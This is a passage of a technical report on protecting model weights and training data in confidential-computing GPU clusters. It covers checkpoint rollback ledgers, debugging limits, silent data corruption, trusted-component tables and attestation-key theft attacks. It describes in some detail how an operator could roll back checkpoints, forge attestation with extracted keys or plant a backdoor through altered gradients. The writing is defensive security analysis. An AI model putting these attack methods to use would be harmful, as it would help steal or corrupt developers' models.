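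An accelerator could decrypt stored data itself. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2022) describes a Graphcore AI chip with experimental circuits that decrypt data and code as fast as the PCIe link delivers them. The host handles only ciphertext and doesn't need a TEE. On a development board, the design slowed training by less than 5%.

### Old checkpoints that pass every check

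In a rollback attack, the operator's storage returns an outdated checkpoint, such as the one from step 81,000 after a run crashes at step 83,000. Every tag is valid and the Merkle root matches, because the developer's servers encrypted that checkpoint with a legitimate key.

A running server can keep a record in memory of what it last wrote and use it to detect when storage returns an older version. A crash erases that record, and an operator can cause a crash by cutting the power. *Rollbaccine* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) points out that a program restarted with older data after a crash can't distinguish this attack from an ordinary crash.

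The simplest harm from restoring an old checkpoint is wasted computing. Setting 8,192 GPUs back by a day costs about $590,000 at $3 per GPU-hour. An engineer would probably notice a lost day, but might not notice a lost hour if software restarts the run automatically. The operator could also undo a fix, such as retraining that removed a backdoor. It could even return some shards from step 81,000 and others from step 82,000, giving the developer a subtly damaged model that passes every tag check.

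A rollback can even leak data if it causes the software to reuse encryption keys and nonces. Suppose the software derives each checkpoint's key from the step number and starts its nonces from 1. After a rollback to step 81,000, the run reaches step 82,000 again with slightly different weights, because large runs rarely repeat exactly. The software then encrypts the new checkpoint with the same key and nonces as the old one, which leaks the differences between the two sets of weights. Using a fresh random key for every save prevents this.

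### Keeping a record of the latest checkpoint

To detect a rollback, the developer needs a record of the latest checkpoint that the operator can't rewind. A careful save goes like this:

1. Each server encrypts and writes its shard, leaving the previous checkpoint in place.
2. One server writes a manifest, a file containing the step number and a hash of every shard.
3. That server sends the manifest's hash to a ledger service, which adds it to a numbered log and signs the entry.
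4. Once the ledger confirms, the servers may delete the previous checkpoint.

On a restart, the servers send the ledger a fresh nonce and get back the latest entry, signed together with the nonce. They load only the checkpoint whose manifest matches that entry. Checking the manifest also detects shards mixed from different checkpoints. If the run crashes between steps 2 and 3, the ledger still points to the previous checkpoint, which still exists.

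Many designs use a monotonic counter, a number that can only go up. *CRISP* (2024) raises a counter each time a program flushes its files to disk, and halts if the counter is ahead of the number stored with the files. But two different manifests can end up with the same number. If a run writes manifest 42 and crashes before the counter moves on from 41, it resumes from 41, and may later write a different manifest 42 and raise the counter. Both manifests then match the counter, so the operator can return either. Recording the manifest's hash prevents this.

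The ledger also has to be stored safely. Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2025) note in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* that Intel TDX and AMD SEV have no built-in trusted counters. Intel's older SGX had them, but according to Sommer and colleagues, each update took 60 to 250 milliseconds and heavy use wore the counters out within days. A run that saves every nine minutes could tolerate that. The bigger problem is that a chip's counter is tied to one machine, but checkpoints move between machines.

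A separate service is therefore better. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) describes Nimble, a service in which a group of TEEs keeps hash chains and a majority must agree on each addition. A training run adds only about 155 entries a day, so a small server in the developer's building, with a backup, would also work.

If the developer runs the key broker, the broker could also keep the ledger. Every restart already has to contact the broker, and it could be set to unwrap keys only for the latest checkpoint. An old checkpoint would then be useless even if a bug made the servers accept it.

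The delay hardly matters for checkpoints, because it adds only one 5-millisecond wait every nine minutes. Sommer's team simulated a counter service with that delay, and waiting for it after every write slowed their storage tests by 7 to 10%. Grouping the writes into batches about 0.28 seconds apart cut the slowdown to about 2.5%.

### What the record can't prevent

The operator can still delete the latest checkpoint, but the servers will then refuse the old one and the run will stop. Chu and colleagues describe this as turning a rollback attack into denial of service.

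Recovering a checkpoint requires a copy that the operator can't delete. Rollbaccine sends disk writes to other machines as well, which slowed most of its tests by at most 19%. For a training run, a different company should hold the copies. Sending a 14-terabyte checkpoint over a 100-gigabit link takes about 19 minutes, so a daily copy is easy and limits the loss to a day of training. The operator can also crash the run just before each save, wasting nine minutes each time, though the developer would soon become suspicious.

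Strict rollback protection also gets in the way of normal work. If training becomes unstable, engineers often go back to an earlier checkpoint and change a setting, which a simple counter would flag as an attack.

Burke and colleagues designed a system called Rebound that allows rollbacks which an authorised person has requested. The ledger still only moves forward, and going back is a new entry:

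| Entry | Event | Checkpoint that servers may load |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | Run saves step 81,000 | Step 81,000 |
| 42 | Run saves step 82,000 | Step 82,000 |
| 43 | Engineer authorises a return to step 81,000 | Step 81,000 |
| 44 | Run saves step 82,000 again | The new step 82,000 |

The list of old checkpoints needs protection too. If it sits in ordinary storage, the operator can show the engineer an outdated list with a valid old signature, and the engineer may pick the wrong checkpoint. Rebound avoids this by tying the history to the latest signed entry. It also logs who asked for each rollback, which helps if the attacker is an employee. Burke's team tested it on software releases, but not on training. It added less than a second to simple builds and under 5% to complex ones.

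### Resuming on a different number of GPUs

After a large failure, the developer may want to continue training on fewer GPUs. If the run shrinks from 8,192 GPUs to 6,144, each GPU needs 2.3 gigabytes of the checkpoint instead of 1.7. The new pieces don't line up with the old shards, so each GPU needs data from two old shards.

If each shard had a single tag, the server would have to read and check both shards in full, 3.4 gigabytes, to use 2.3 gigabytes. With a tag on every megabyte, it can read little more than it needs. Real layouts are messier because tensor parallelism splits individual matrices.

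Resizing also loosens the limits on keys, because a server needs the data keys for every shard it reads. The broker should get the new shard assignment from the coordinator's signed membership list. An operator could exploit resizes the same way as faked failures, so a person should approve each resize.

### Handing over the finished weights

The finished model is smaller than a checkpoint because it leaves out the optimizer state and the full-precision copy of the weights. A trillion weights in bf16 take up 2 terabytes.

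The developer shouldn't give the recipient the checkpoint keys, because they also decrypt the optimizer state. Instead, an export program in an attested virtual machine can load the latest checkpoint, keep only the bf16 weights, and encrypt them with a new key. It then wraps that key with the recipient's public key. If the recipient is a confidential cluster that will run the model, the developer's broker can hold the key until the cluster passes attestation.

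Storage companies have started to sell products for this. On 22 September 2026, VAST Data (2026) announced DataEnclave, for model developers who don't want another organisation's administrators to be able to inspect their weights. According to *Vast Data launches confidential computing service for sensitive workloads* (Gillin, 2026), it attests the hardware and software before decrypting anything, and leaves the keys in each customer's own key-management system. A developer's base weights and a customer's fine-tuned weights can run together under separate keys. DataEnclave logs every key release, but it keeps the log in VAST's database, so a cautious developer would want a copy elsewhere. The product is for running models on sensitive data and doesn't address saving checkpoints from a large training run.

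The confidential-computing company OPAQUE has proposed the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard that ties model weights to approved hardware. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reports that the standard's public demonstration used synthetic attestation evidence instead of evidence from real chips.

If the recipient gets the weights in plaintext, the developer has to rely on contracts. The export program is also dangerous, because it is built to take the model out of the cluster. Two terabytes can cross one 800-gigabit network card in 20 seconds. Attestation wouldn't stop a dishonest engineer who can sign code, since the servers would accept a program with that engineer's signature even if it sent the weights elsewhere. The developer can reduce this risk by requiring several people to sign any program that can export weights, and by having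 the broker record each export in the ledger.

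## How can engineers debug a run that the operator cannot see into?

When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs, the job stopped 466 times in 54 days, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta had planned 47 of these stops. Hardware caused about 78% of the 419 unplanned stops, and GPU problems alone caused 58.7%.

Newer, larger runs still fail often. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, or about nine a day with eight GPUs per server. Hardware again caused 78% of them, most often through faulty GPU memory.

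With 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar's team expects a failure every 18 minutes, nearly three times the rate if failures had grown in proportion to cluster size from the smaller job. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites a lower estimate of one every 30 minutes. At one failure every 18 minutes, the GPUs would train only 44% of the time if each failure stopped the whole cluster for a ten-minute restart. Meta raised this to 80% by restarting only the affected copy of the model while the other copies kept training.

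Most failures produce an error message. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counted the incidents in 778,135 training jobs over three months. About 72% came with a clear signal, and another 17% were deliberate restarts to change code or data. Hangs, in which a job stops making progress without an error, made up 10%. Only 0.3% produced NaN ("not a number", the result of an invalid calculation such as zero divided by zero). But a NaN can come from bad data, a software bug or a faulty chip, so NaN incidents in two large jobs took 71 minutes on average to resolve, compared with 93 seconds for an error in a GPU program.

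When there is no error message, engineers have to look inside the machine. Confidential mode limits what they can see there.

### What confidential mode turns off

NVIDIA imposes these limits mainly to guard against side channels, which are indirect clues that leak a secret without anyone reading it. For example, a count of a chip's memory accesses could reveal the size of a model's layers.

| Tool | What engineers use it for | In confidential mode | Why |
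|---|---|---|---|
| Performance counters | Finding out why a GPU program is slow | Off | The counts hint at what the program is doing |
| Kernel profiling | Recording each program (kernel) that runs on the GPU | Off | The records could carry protected data out |
| Event timing | Timing a stretch of GPU work | Unsupported | Precise times can depend on secret data |
| JTAG | Examining a chip's internal state through test pins | Off | It could expose data directly |
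| Management controller | Repairing a server remotely | Basic health readings only | It normally gives a technician full access to the server |

Neither the operator nor the developer can use the profiling tools, because NVIDIA turns off the counters for the whole GPU. Asad and Grunseid could still trace the commands the CPU sent to the GPU, profile the CPU and measure total throughput. Engineers can also still collect logs and stack traces (lists of the functions a program is currently running) inside the confidential virtual machine, because both come from the CPU.

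The timing functions can return negative numbers. Asad and Grunseid describe this as intentional, but NVIDIA wrote in its August 2025 release notes that it might support the functions in a future release. Asad and Grunseid got around the restriction by reading the chip's clock register to time GPU work. They had to change their software this way because it normally times several versions of an operation and picks the fastest, and the bad timings made it choose poorly.

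### NVIDIA's debugging mode

Engineers can profile software written for confidential computing in a GPU mode called CC-DevTools. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, data still takes the encrypted path through bounce buffers, but the performance counters work. A copy of NVIDIA slides, *Hopper Confidential Computing How it Works under the Hood*, describes the protections as off and the driver as using the same paths as in full confidential mode. Engineers can therefore measure realistic performance, but shouldn't load anything secret.

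A GPU in CC-DevTools mode fails attestation, so a key broker won't give it the keys to real weights or data. In full confidential mode, the driver also blocks work until someone sets a "ready" flag, normally after attestation. In CC-DevTools the flag is already set, so the GPU will run programs without attestation, and software that checked only the flag would treat an unprotected GPU as safe.

Switching a GPU to CC-DevTools mode requires a reset that wipes its memory, so engineers can't attach a profiler to a live run that has started to misbehave. The developer also shouldn't let the key broker release keys to servers in this mode for debugging, because the operator could then boot any server in CC-DevTools and receive the keys.

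The mode is most useful on a few separate servers, with random weights and made-up text. The speed of most GPU arithmetic doesn't depend on the numbers, so performance should be close to that of the real run. Expert parallelism is an exception, because the text determines which GPUs get the most work.

### Two groups with different needs

The operator needs to know which part to replace, but it doesn't need weights or gradients for that. It can still see power draw, temperatures, failed network links and unresponsive servers. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that 2 to 5% of hardware at IBM failed each month and that many failures needed repair by the vendor. If that is a share of servers, a cluster of 12,500 servers would have 250 to 625 to repair each month, so technicians from several companies may handle them.

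When training goes wrong, the developer's engineers look for the cause in the loss (the model's measured error), the size of the gradients, logs and sometimes individual weights. But the developer may not want hundreds of engineers to be able to copy the weights, since any of them could be dishonest or have a password stolen.

Operators can also miss faults that develop during a run. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) studied 15 faulty servers from a cloud provider. The provider tests a server by running a small training job with known answers, but only when no customer is using it. Some of the 15 passed at first and began to fail after customers trained on them. The developer therefore has to do its own testing during a run that lasts months.

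### One GPU that adds wrongly

One GPU among 100,000 can start returning wrong sums without reporting an error. This is called silent data corruption, and it usually comes from a manufacturing defect or wear that appears only at certain temperatures or loads. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Google estimated it happened every week or two while training Gemini. Meta blamed it for six of the interruptions to Llama 3's training.

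A GPU that makes arithmetic errors can look healthy to the operator. Error-correcting memory detects bits that flip in storage, not wrong calculations. Encryption doesn't catch the error either, because the GPU computes the wrong sum before giving it a valid authentication tag. Attestation also passes because the firmware is genuine.

The developer might not notice for some time that a server is making errors. ByteDance's software raises an alarm if the loss or the gradient size jumps fivefold, but on the worst of the servers Ma and colleagues tested, the errors never changed the gradient by more than about 5% of its size. Some of these servers still caused sudden jumps in the loss during fine-tuning, and in some cases ruined the model.

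Checks inside the training program can catch smaller errors. *TrainSDC* (2026) describes software that recomputes part of the model's attention calculation and watches for unusual values. If something looks wrong, it repeats the step before updating the weights. In tests on two small models, the software caught 63% and 71% of injected errors, but only 41 to 43% when just ten numbers were wrong. It raised one false alarm in 1,628 steps. At the 20 seconds per step that Salpekar's team reports, that rate would mean repeating two or three steps a day, though a larger cluster might have more false alarms.

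An all-reduce spreads a faulty GPU's error to every other GPU, so an alarm doesn't identify the source. ByteDance therefore has every server run one training step on a small model with fixed weights and input, then compares the results bit by bit. This test suits a confidential cluster because it contains no secrets, so the developer can send the operator the full result as evidence. NVIDIA's diagnostic tool catches only 70% of these faults, according to Wan and colleagues.

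If every server passes, ByteDance repeats a cut-down version of the real job on groups of servers. Suppose there are 24 servers, numbered 0 to 23:

1. Split them into six groups of four consecutive servers. The group with servers 12 to 15 gives a wrong result.
2. Split them again, putting every sixth server in the same group. The group with servers 1, 7, 13 and 19 gives a wrong result.
3. Only server 13 is in both groups, so it is the faulty one.

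This works if only one server is faulty, which ByteDance says is typical, and if the fault appears both times. In a confidential cluster, attested servers can do all of this without anyone seeing the data.

The message to the operator then needs to include only the server's number, the GPU's serial number, the name of the failed test and the time of the failure. The coordinator replaces the whole server with a spare, because its eight GPUs share one confidential virtual machine. Training resumes from a checkpoint saved before the errors began.

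A technician can now replace the faulty GPU without seeing anything secret, since a reset has wiped the memory and keys. The new GPU has a different identity, so the developer has to add it to the list of approved hardware. The server should then pass the fixed test many times and attest before it becomes a spare.

The operator may not be able to reproduce the fault. ByteDance once needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find the faulty machines. The operator and its customer should agree in advance that a failed test is enough to justify replacing a GPU. Otherwise, the operator may return the same GPU to the run.

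### How much data may leave

Engineers need measurements from the cluster, but anything that carries measurements out could also carry secrets. The table shows how long an attacker would need to smuggle a 2-terabyte model out of a 100,000-GPU cluster through different kinds of reports, if the attacker controlled every byte:

| Data that leaves the cluster | Time to carry 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| One 4-byte loss value per 20-second step | About 317,000 years |
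| Ten 4-byte measurements per GPU per minute | 347 days |
| 1 kilobyte of log text per GPU per second | 5.6 hours |
| 1 megabyte of trace data per GPU every 20 seconds | 7 minutes |

The last row is roughly what Meta's tool for diagnosing hangs could collect. It uses up to a megabyte of records per GPU, fetches data every 5 to 20 seconds, and works out which GPUs are waiting for which. If 71 GPUs are waiting for an all-reduce that the 72nd never joined, the 72nd is the likely cause. Salpekar's team caused about 1,500 hangs on purpose, and the tool identified the right server in 97.8% of them.

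A debugging tool that uses records from the communication library, rather than the GPU's performance counters, should work in confidential mode. The analysis should run inside an attested virtual machine so that only the conclusion has to leave, such as "server 812 didn't join the all-reduce".

The same approach works for weights. In one of Meta's cases of silent corruption, 32 consecutive weights out of 2 trillion jumped by more than 10 million. Engineers found the faulty server by working out which one held those weights. A program inside the cluster could do this search and report the server, the layer and the number of bad weights, so no engineer would have to see their values.

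Limiting the amount of data doesn't protect small secrets. An encryption key is only 32 bytes, and a few lines of text can describe the settings that made a run succeed, so the developer also has to control what each report contains.

### Apple's rules, and what changes for training

Apple has published a strict design for this problem. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the servers have no remote shell (a way to type commands on a machine from elsewhere), interactive debugger or general-purpose logging system, and they can't load new code while running. Only logs and metrics that Apple has specified in advance can leave a server, after several independent layers of review. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* says the company has published the source code of the program that filters the logs, so outsiders can check it.

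A training cluster could use the same logging rule. Each metric would have a fixed name, type and maximum size, and a filter in the measured boot image would block everything else. Training code could fill in the values but not add new fields. Crash dumps, which copy a program's memory and may contain weights or keys, would stay inside the protected environment.

Other parts of Apple's design are harder to copy. Apple's servers delete a user's data after answering a request, so Apple can restart a faulty server without losing much. A training run has to preserve its state for months, and the fault may be in that state. If a checkpoint contains corrupted weights, restarting from it reloads them.

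Training code also changes much more often. ByteDance restarted one 1,000-GPU job 28 times in ten days, partly to change the training method. If every new metric needed several reviews, engineers would be tempted to approve a loose format that allowed anything. Training software often compiles new code as it runs. Apple forbids this, but a training cluster would have to allow its compiler to do it and trust that compiler.

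Apple publishes its software images so that anyone can check what software handles users' data. A developer won't want to publish its training code, but it could publish only the hashes and let an independent auditor read the code.

### Opening a shell in an emergency

Engineers may still need a shell when a problem doesn't fit any existing test. Apple rejects shell access even in emergencies because it is very hard to limit what someone does with it. An administrator trying to rescue data during an outage might copy private data by accident, and criminals try to steal administrators' passwords to get this access.

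A developer who wants to allow emergency access could handle it like an export of weights, requiring at least two people to sign each request and the key broker to log it. Each session would last at most an hour. Publishing a hash of each log entry would let an auditor detect a missing entry without revealing what had gone wrong.

Limiting the shell's output rate would help prevent theft of the weights. At 10 kilobytes per second, an hour-long session could send out at most 36 megabytes. But a network key fits on one line, and leaking it would expose any recorded traffic it had encrypted. The safest order is to remove the server from the run, delete its network and checkpoint keys, and only then open the shell. Engineers could still examine the weights and gradients in that server's memory, but the session wouldn't expose the rest of the cluster.

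Deleting the keys also stops the server from communicating, so this doesn't work for faults that appear only during a full run. To diagnose those faults, engineers would have to add a new measurement to the training code, have it reviewed, and wait for the fault to happen again.

### Reproducing a fault on test data

Engineers can rerun a failing step elsewhere with artificial weights and text, so debugging it exposes no secrets. They can then use CC-DevTools or turn off confidential mode, and share the results with NVIDIA or the operator.

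This works well for software bugs and slow code, but less well for silent corruption. When Ma's team first tested the 15 faulty servers with a 16-layer model, three made no errors. All three made errors in a later test with a 32-layer model, though one server's errors were tiny. A test that differs from the real job can miss the fault, so a developer should also be able to replay the real step inside the boundary.

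Engineers have to control the replay carefully because ordinary training gives slightly different results each time, even on healthy GPUs. Salpekar's team disabled some fast versions of operations and fixed the order of the data, so any difference between two runs then pointed to faulty hardware.

### What this costs

Nobody seems to have published how much longer it takes to debug a training run in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid describe one difficulty they had with a confidential GPU, which after some tests stayed in a bad state where it looked fully busy but did less work. This made an early test show a 16% slowdown for a workload that really slowed by 2%, so they rebooted before every measurement. In a training cluster, each reboot would also require attesting the server again.

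NaN incidents at ByteDance took 71 minutes on average. As a rough estimate, leaving 100,000 GPUs idle for that long at $3 per GPU-hour would cost about $360,000. A 90-day run with an incident every week or two would have 6 to 13 of them. If confidential mode doubled the time each one took, the extra cost would be $2 million to $5 million, far less than the $86 million from a 13% slowdown.

The cost would be much higher if the whole cluster had to wait for a diagnosis. Salpekar's team took several hours to several days to trace each case of numerical errors or silent corruption to a server, and leaving the cluster idle for one day would cost $7.2 million. When a job hangs, ByteDance avoids a long wait by removing a group of suspect servers and looking for the cause later. In a 9,600-GPU job, this usually takes out six or seven healthy servers along with one or two faulty ones. On a confidential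 cluster, the removed servers no longer hold keys, so technicians can restart them in ordinary mode and use any profiler or test.

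## How much more must be trusted as the boundary grows?

Going from one confidential GPU to a cluster mostly adds copies of parts already in the TCB, and an attacker may need to break only one of them. It adds relatively few new kinds of part, because encryption removes the need to trust most of the network and storage.

A failure in a part marked "trusted" in the table below could expose the weights or training data, or change them unnoticed. An attacker who controls a part marked "removed" can still stop the run or study its traffic patterns, but can't read the data or alter it undetected.

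| Part | One GPU | Eight GPUs | Vera Rubin rack | Cluster | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU and its TEE firmware | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted | Intel or AMD (NVIDIA in the rack) |
| GPU and its firmware | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted | NVIDIA |
| Guest operating system and GPU driver | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted | Linux developers, NVIDIA |
| Hypervisor and host software | Removed | Removed | Removed | Removed | Operator |
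| NVLink switches and fabric manager | None | Trusted on Hopper, probably removed on Blackwell | Unclear | Unclear | NVIDIA |
| Network cards | Removed | Removed | Trusted if they encrypt | Trusted if they encrypt | NVIDIA and others |
| Switches between servers | Removed | Removed | Removed | Removed, unless they add up plaintext gradients | NVIDIA and others |
| Storage | Removed | Removed | Removed | Removed, if a ledger detects old checkpoints | Operator |
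| Job scheduler | None | None | Removed by the membership list | Removed by the membership list | Operator |
| Coordinator | None | None | Trusted | Trusted | Developer |
| Key broker | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted | Developer |
| Training code | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted | Developer, open-source projects |

Encryption alone doesn't remove the need to trust the job scheduler, the program that assigns parts of a job to servers. The operator usually runs the scheduler and could use it to add any machine to the run. The coordinator's signed membership list prevents this.

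The NVLink row matters most in a rack. NVIDIA says the switch trays in its Grace Blackwell racks run a Linux-based operating system. If Vera Rubin's trays are similar and the switches handle plaintext, the developer also has to trust nine switch trays in every rack, each running its own operating system.

A developer can also end up trusting outside attestation services. Intel's service sends a GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's and copies NVIDIA's verdict into its own signed result, so anyone who took over either service could get a fake GPU accepted. A developer can avoid relying on these services by checking the signatures on its own computers, though it still needs the chipmakers' certificates and revocation lists.

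Training code probably grows more than any other trusted part. On one GPU it can be a short program, but a cluster needs software that splits the model, moves data between servers, saves checkpoints and recovers from failures. Much of that software comes from open-source projects.

A developer can have fewer suppliers to trust as the machine grows. For example, NVIDIA makes the CPUs, GPUs, switches and network cards in a Vera Rubin rack. But this also means a mistake at NVIDIA could affect all of these components.

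### The chance that something is compromised

Suppose an attacker has a one-in-10,000 chance of compromising each device, independently of the others. In a cluster of 10,000 devices, the chance that the attacker compromises at least one is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or 63%. To bring this down to 1%, the chance of compromising each device would have to be 100 times lower.

Now suppose instead that all the devices share one flaw, and the attacker has a one-in-10,000 chance of finding it:

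| Devices | Chance of at least one compromise, if independent | Chance of at least one compromise, if all share one flaw | Average number compromised, in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 0.01% | 0.0008 |
| 72 | 0.7% | 0.01% | 0.0072 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.01% | 1 |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 0.01% | 10 |

Independent failures and a shared flaw give the attacker the same number of devices on average. With independent failures, the attacker probably gets a few, while a shared flaw usually gives them nothing and occasionally gives them the whole cluster. Assuming independence therefore overstates the chance of a breach and understates its consequences.

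Devices in a training cluster are far from independent. The 100,000 GPUs all run the same firmware, and the CPUs share theirs. The chance of a shared flaw is probably much higher than one in 10,000, because researchers keep finding such flaws. The blog Unmitigated Risk lists one from February 2025, when Google found that AMD's CPUs used an insecure hash to check signatures on microcode, the low-level code inside a processor. An attacker could use the flaw to load malicious microcode on a server running confidential virtual machines.

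When Intel fixes such a flaw, it adds new signed components to the TCB, and everyone involved has to install them, according to Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation*.

A stolen signing key would also affect every device. A thief with NVIDIA's firmware key could run malicious firmware on any GPU. Attestation should still catch it, because the firmware's hash wouldn't match the reference values, unless the thief could change those too. A flaw in genuine firmware is harder to catch because the firmware's hash matches.

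The operator also doesn't attack at random. It chooses which servers to tamper with, and one technician could modify a whole row of them.

### What one bad GPU can do

The chance of losing the model differs from the 63% chance of at least one compromise. Suppose a developer trains a model with a trillion weights on 8,192 GPUs in 1,024 servers. The GPUs hold 32 copies of the model, each spread over 256 GPUs in 32 servers.

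An attacker who controls one GPU gets its shard of 3.9 billion weights, which is 0.4% of the model and takes up 7.8 gigabytes in bf16. The attacker also sees the summed gradients for that shard and some of the activations. With tensor parallelism, the activations can include the complete output of a layer, because every GPU that shares the layer receives the total. With enough inputs and outputs, the attacker might be able to estimate the other GPUs' weights, but it isn't clear how well this would work on a large model.

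A compromised CPU is worse because its confidential virtual machine controls all eight GPUs in the server and may also hold network and checkpoint keys. The attacker gets at least 3% of the model, and possibly much more if the servers share a group key.

Splitting the model into more shards makes theft harder, while keeping more copies makes it easier, because the thief can take each shard from any copy. A thief who broke into servers at random would need about 120 of the 1,024 to collect every shard. The operator knows or can guess which server holds which shard, so it needs only 32. Assigning servers random positions and hiding those positions from the operator would help, though traffic patterns might still reveal them.

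Sharding does not protect against a flaw that all the servers share. Using CPUs from two manufacturers can help, but only if each copy of the model is split between them, for example with its first layers on Intel servers and its last layers on AMD servers. A flaw in one brand would then expose only half of the model. If half the copies ran entirely on Intel servers and the other half on AMD servers, a flaw in either brand would expose a complete model.

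One bad GPU can do more harm by changing the gradients. Suppose the 32 copies of the model each compute a gradient of 1 for some weight, so the total should be 32. If a bad GPU sends −63 instead, the total becomes −32 and the weight moves in the wrong direction. The GPU's message still passes authentication because the GPU has the keys. Adding more copies doesn't dilute the attack, since the bad GPU can send a bigger number.

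A change this crude would probably show up as a jump in the loss. An attacker planting a backdoor would make small changes over many steps. The fixed tests that find faulty GPUs wouldn't catch these changes, because a malicious GPU can compute correctly whenever it detects a test.

The developer could limit the damage by comparing the copies' gradients and ignoring outliers before adding the rest. But each GPU would then have to receive 31 separate gradients, about 16 times the traffic of a ring all-reduce.

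Repeating a sample of the work takes less compute than repeating all of it. Another server could recompute a random 1% of each GPU's steps and compare the results. A GPU that returned false results in 100 steps would have a 63% chance of being caught, and one that did so in 300 steps would have a 95% chance. Each GPU would have to commit to its result, by sending a hash of it, before it was told whether that step would be checked. The developer would also need to make the arithmetic exactly repeatable, which slows the computation.

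### Stolen attestation keys

In 2025, researchers published two practical physical attacks on servers with TEEs. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that both place a small device between a server's memory modules and their slots. The CPUs' memory encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext, which leaks secrets.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built their attack device from second-hand equipment for under $1,000; earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. They recovered attestation keys from Intel servers with fully updated firmware. With such a key, they could sign a report claiming that any program was running inside a TEE. They also passed NVIDIA's confidential-computing checks using a GPU report from a different computer, while running the work without TEE protection. On AMD's newest CPUs, they recovered signing keys from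 software inside a confidential virtual machine.

Intel and AMD don't plan to fix this. Intel repeats in its notice *TEE.fail* (2025) that such physical attacks are out of scope, and it told the researchers that a microcode update couldn't change the memory encryption. AMD also put the attack out of scope and planned no mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

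After the researchers built a bot that produced fake reports with a genuine key, Intel updated its revocation lists so that those reports would fail verification. Verifiers that use an old copy of the list will still accept them. Revocation also works only on keys that Intel knows someone has stolen, and a spy would keep the theft secret.

Some attacks don't require physical access to the server. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, May 2026) describes a software attack that extracts the secret from which AMD's Milan CPUs, the first generation with SEV-SNP, derive their attestation keys. An attacker who controls the host could use the secret to forge an attestation report for any firmware version. Part of the flaw is in code that AMD built permanently into the chips, so an update can't remove it. AMD replied that it saw no need to act, because the attack depends on a previously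 disclosed vulnerability. A developer can refuse to use Milan CPUs, but has no such option if someone finds a similar flaw in the CPUs that the whole cluster uses.

One stolen key is enough to put one fake server in a training run. Sakurai points out that the chipmaker's certificate ties each key to a particular chip. If the coordinator accepts only listed CPUs and rejects duplicates, an outsider cannot use a key from some other server to join.

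But the operator has the listed servers and could take one offline for a supposed repair, extract its key, and bring it back without a working TEE. The report would pass verification, and the GPUs would attest correctly because they are genuine. The coordinator would then send the job's keys to a machine whose memory the operator can read. In the earlier example, the operator would need to do this 32 times to steal the whole model, which is slow but well within the means of a large company or a government.

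These attacks were on Intel and AMD CPUs. They don't show whether NVIDIA's Vera CPUs are vulnerable to the same methods.

### Which algorithms the proof depends on

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They made the discoveries separately while testing unreleased AI models. The companies did not name any algorithm or disclose their methods, and said the weaknesses weren't an immediate threat to the public.

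The two companies said the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers and rely on different mathematics. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

The public therefore can't tell whether the weaknesses affect attestation, but some of the algorithms used in attestation are known. Intel's TDX reports carry an ECDSA P-256 signature, and Shen and Qin describe AMD's attestation key as an ECDSA key too. With ECDSA, a chip signs with a private key and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The method is secure only if nobody can compute the private key from the public one.

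Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper omits the details of NVIDIA's authentication algorithms. The driver and GPU agree on their keys through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which depends on an assumption similar to ECDSA's. A large enough quantum computer would break both ECDSA and Diffie-Hellman.

Anyone who broke ECDSA could compute any chip's private key from its certificate and forge reports for the whole cluster without opening a server. Breaking Diffie-Hellman would let an operator who had recorded the traffic between CPUs and GPUs decrypt it years later, including the weights in every checkpoint.

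The US National Security Agency (NSA) warned on 2 December that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications and that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). The equipment warning is a particular worry for confidential computing, because the code that checks the first signature at boot often cannot be changed.

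Vendors have started to move, but it is unclear when Intel, AMD and NVIDIA will replace the signatures in their attestation reports:

- In its platform security report, Intel (2026) lists memory encryption and microcode authentication as ready for quantum computers. Neither of these is the signature on a TDX report.
- The Trusted Computing Group, which sets the standard for TPMs, added two post-quantum algorithms in March, as it announced in *New spec implements PQC measures to mitigate quantum attacks* (2026). One of them, ML-DSA, can sign attestation reports, and the other, ML-KEM, is for agreeing on keys. Manufacturers still have to build TPMs that support them.

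Developers could have the key broker encrypt the job's keys with both ML-KEM and an older method, without waiting for the chipmakers, so that an attacker would have to break both. This needs no new hardware, because a TDX report contains only a hash of the virtual machine's public key, and the hash is the same size for any kind of key. It would keep someone who recorded the broker's messages from decrypting them later, but it wouldn't stop someone who could forge the report, since they could put in a hash of their own key.

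Using two methods also protects against a flaw in the newer one. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers using one of the company's models significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, and improved an attack on a weakened version of AES. Neither result affects systems in use, but a confidential cluster uses AES almost everywhere, including on NVLink, on the network and in storage. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, describes the ability to change algorithms quickly as a better measure of readiness than faith in any one algorithm. A developer can change the cipher for checkpoints in software, but can't change the NVLink cipher because it is built into the GPU's circuits.

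### Guards and encryption

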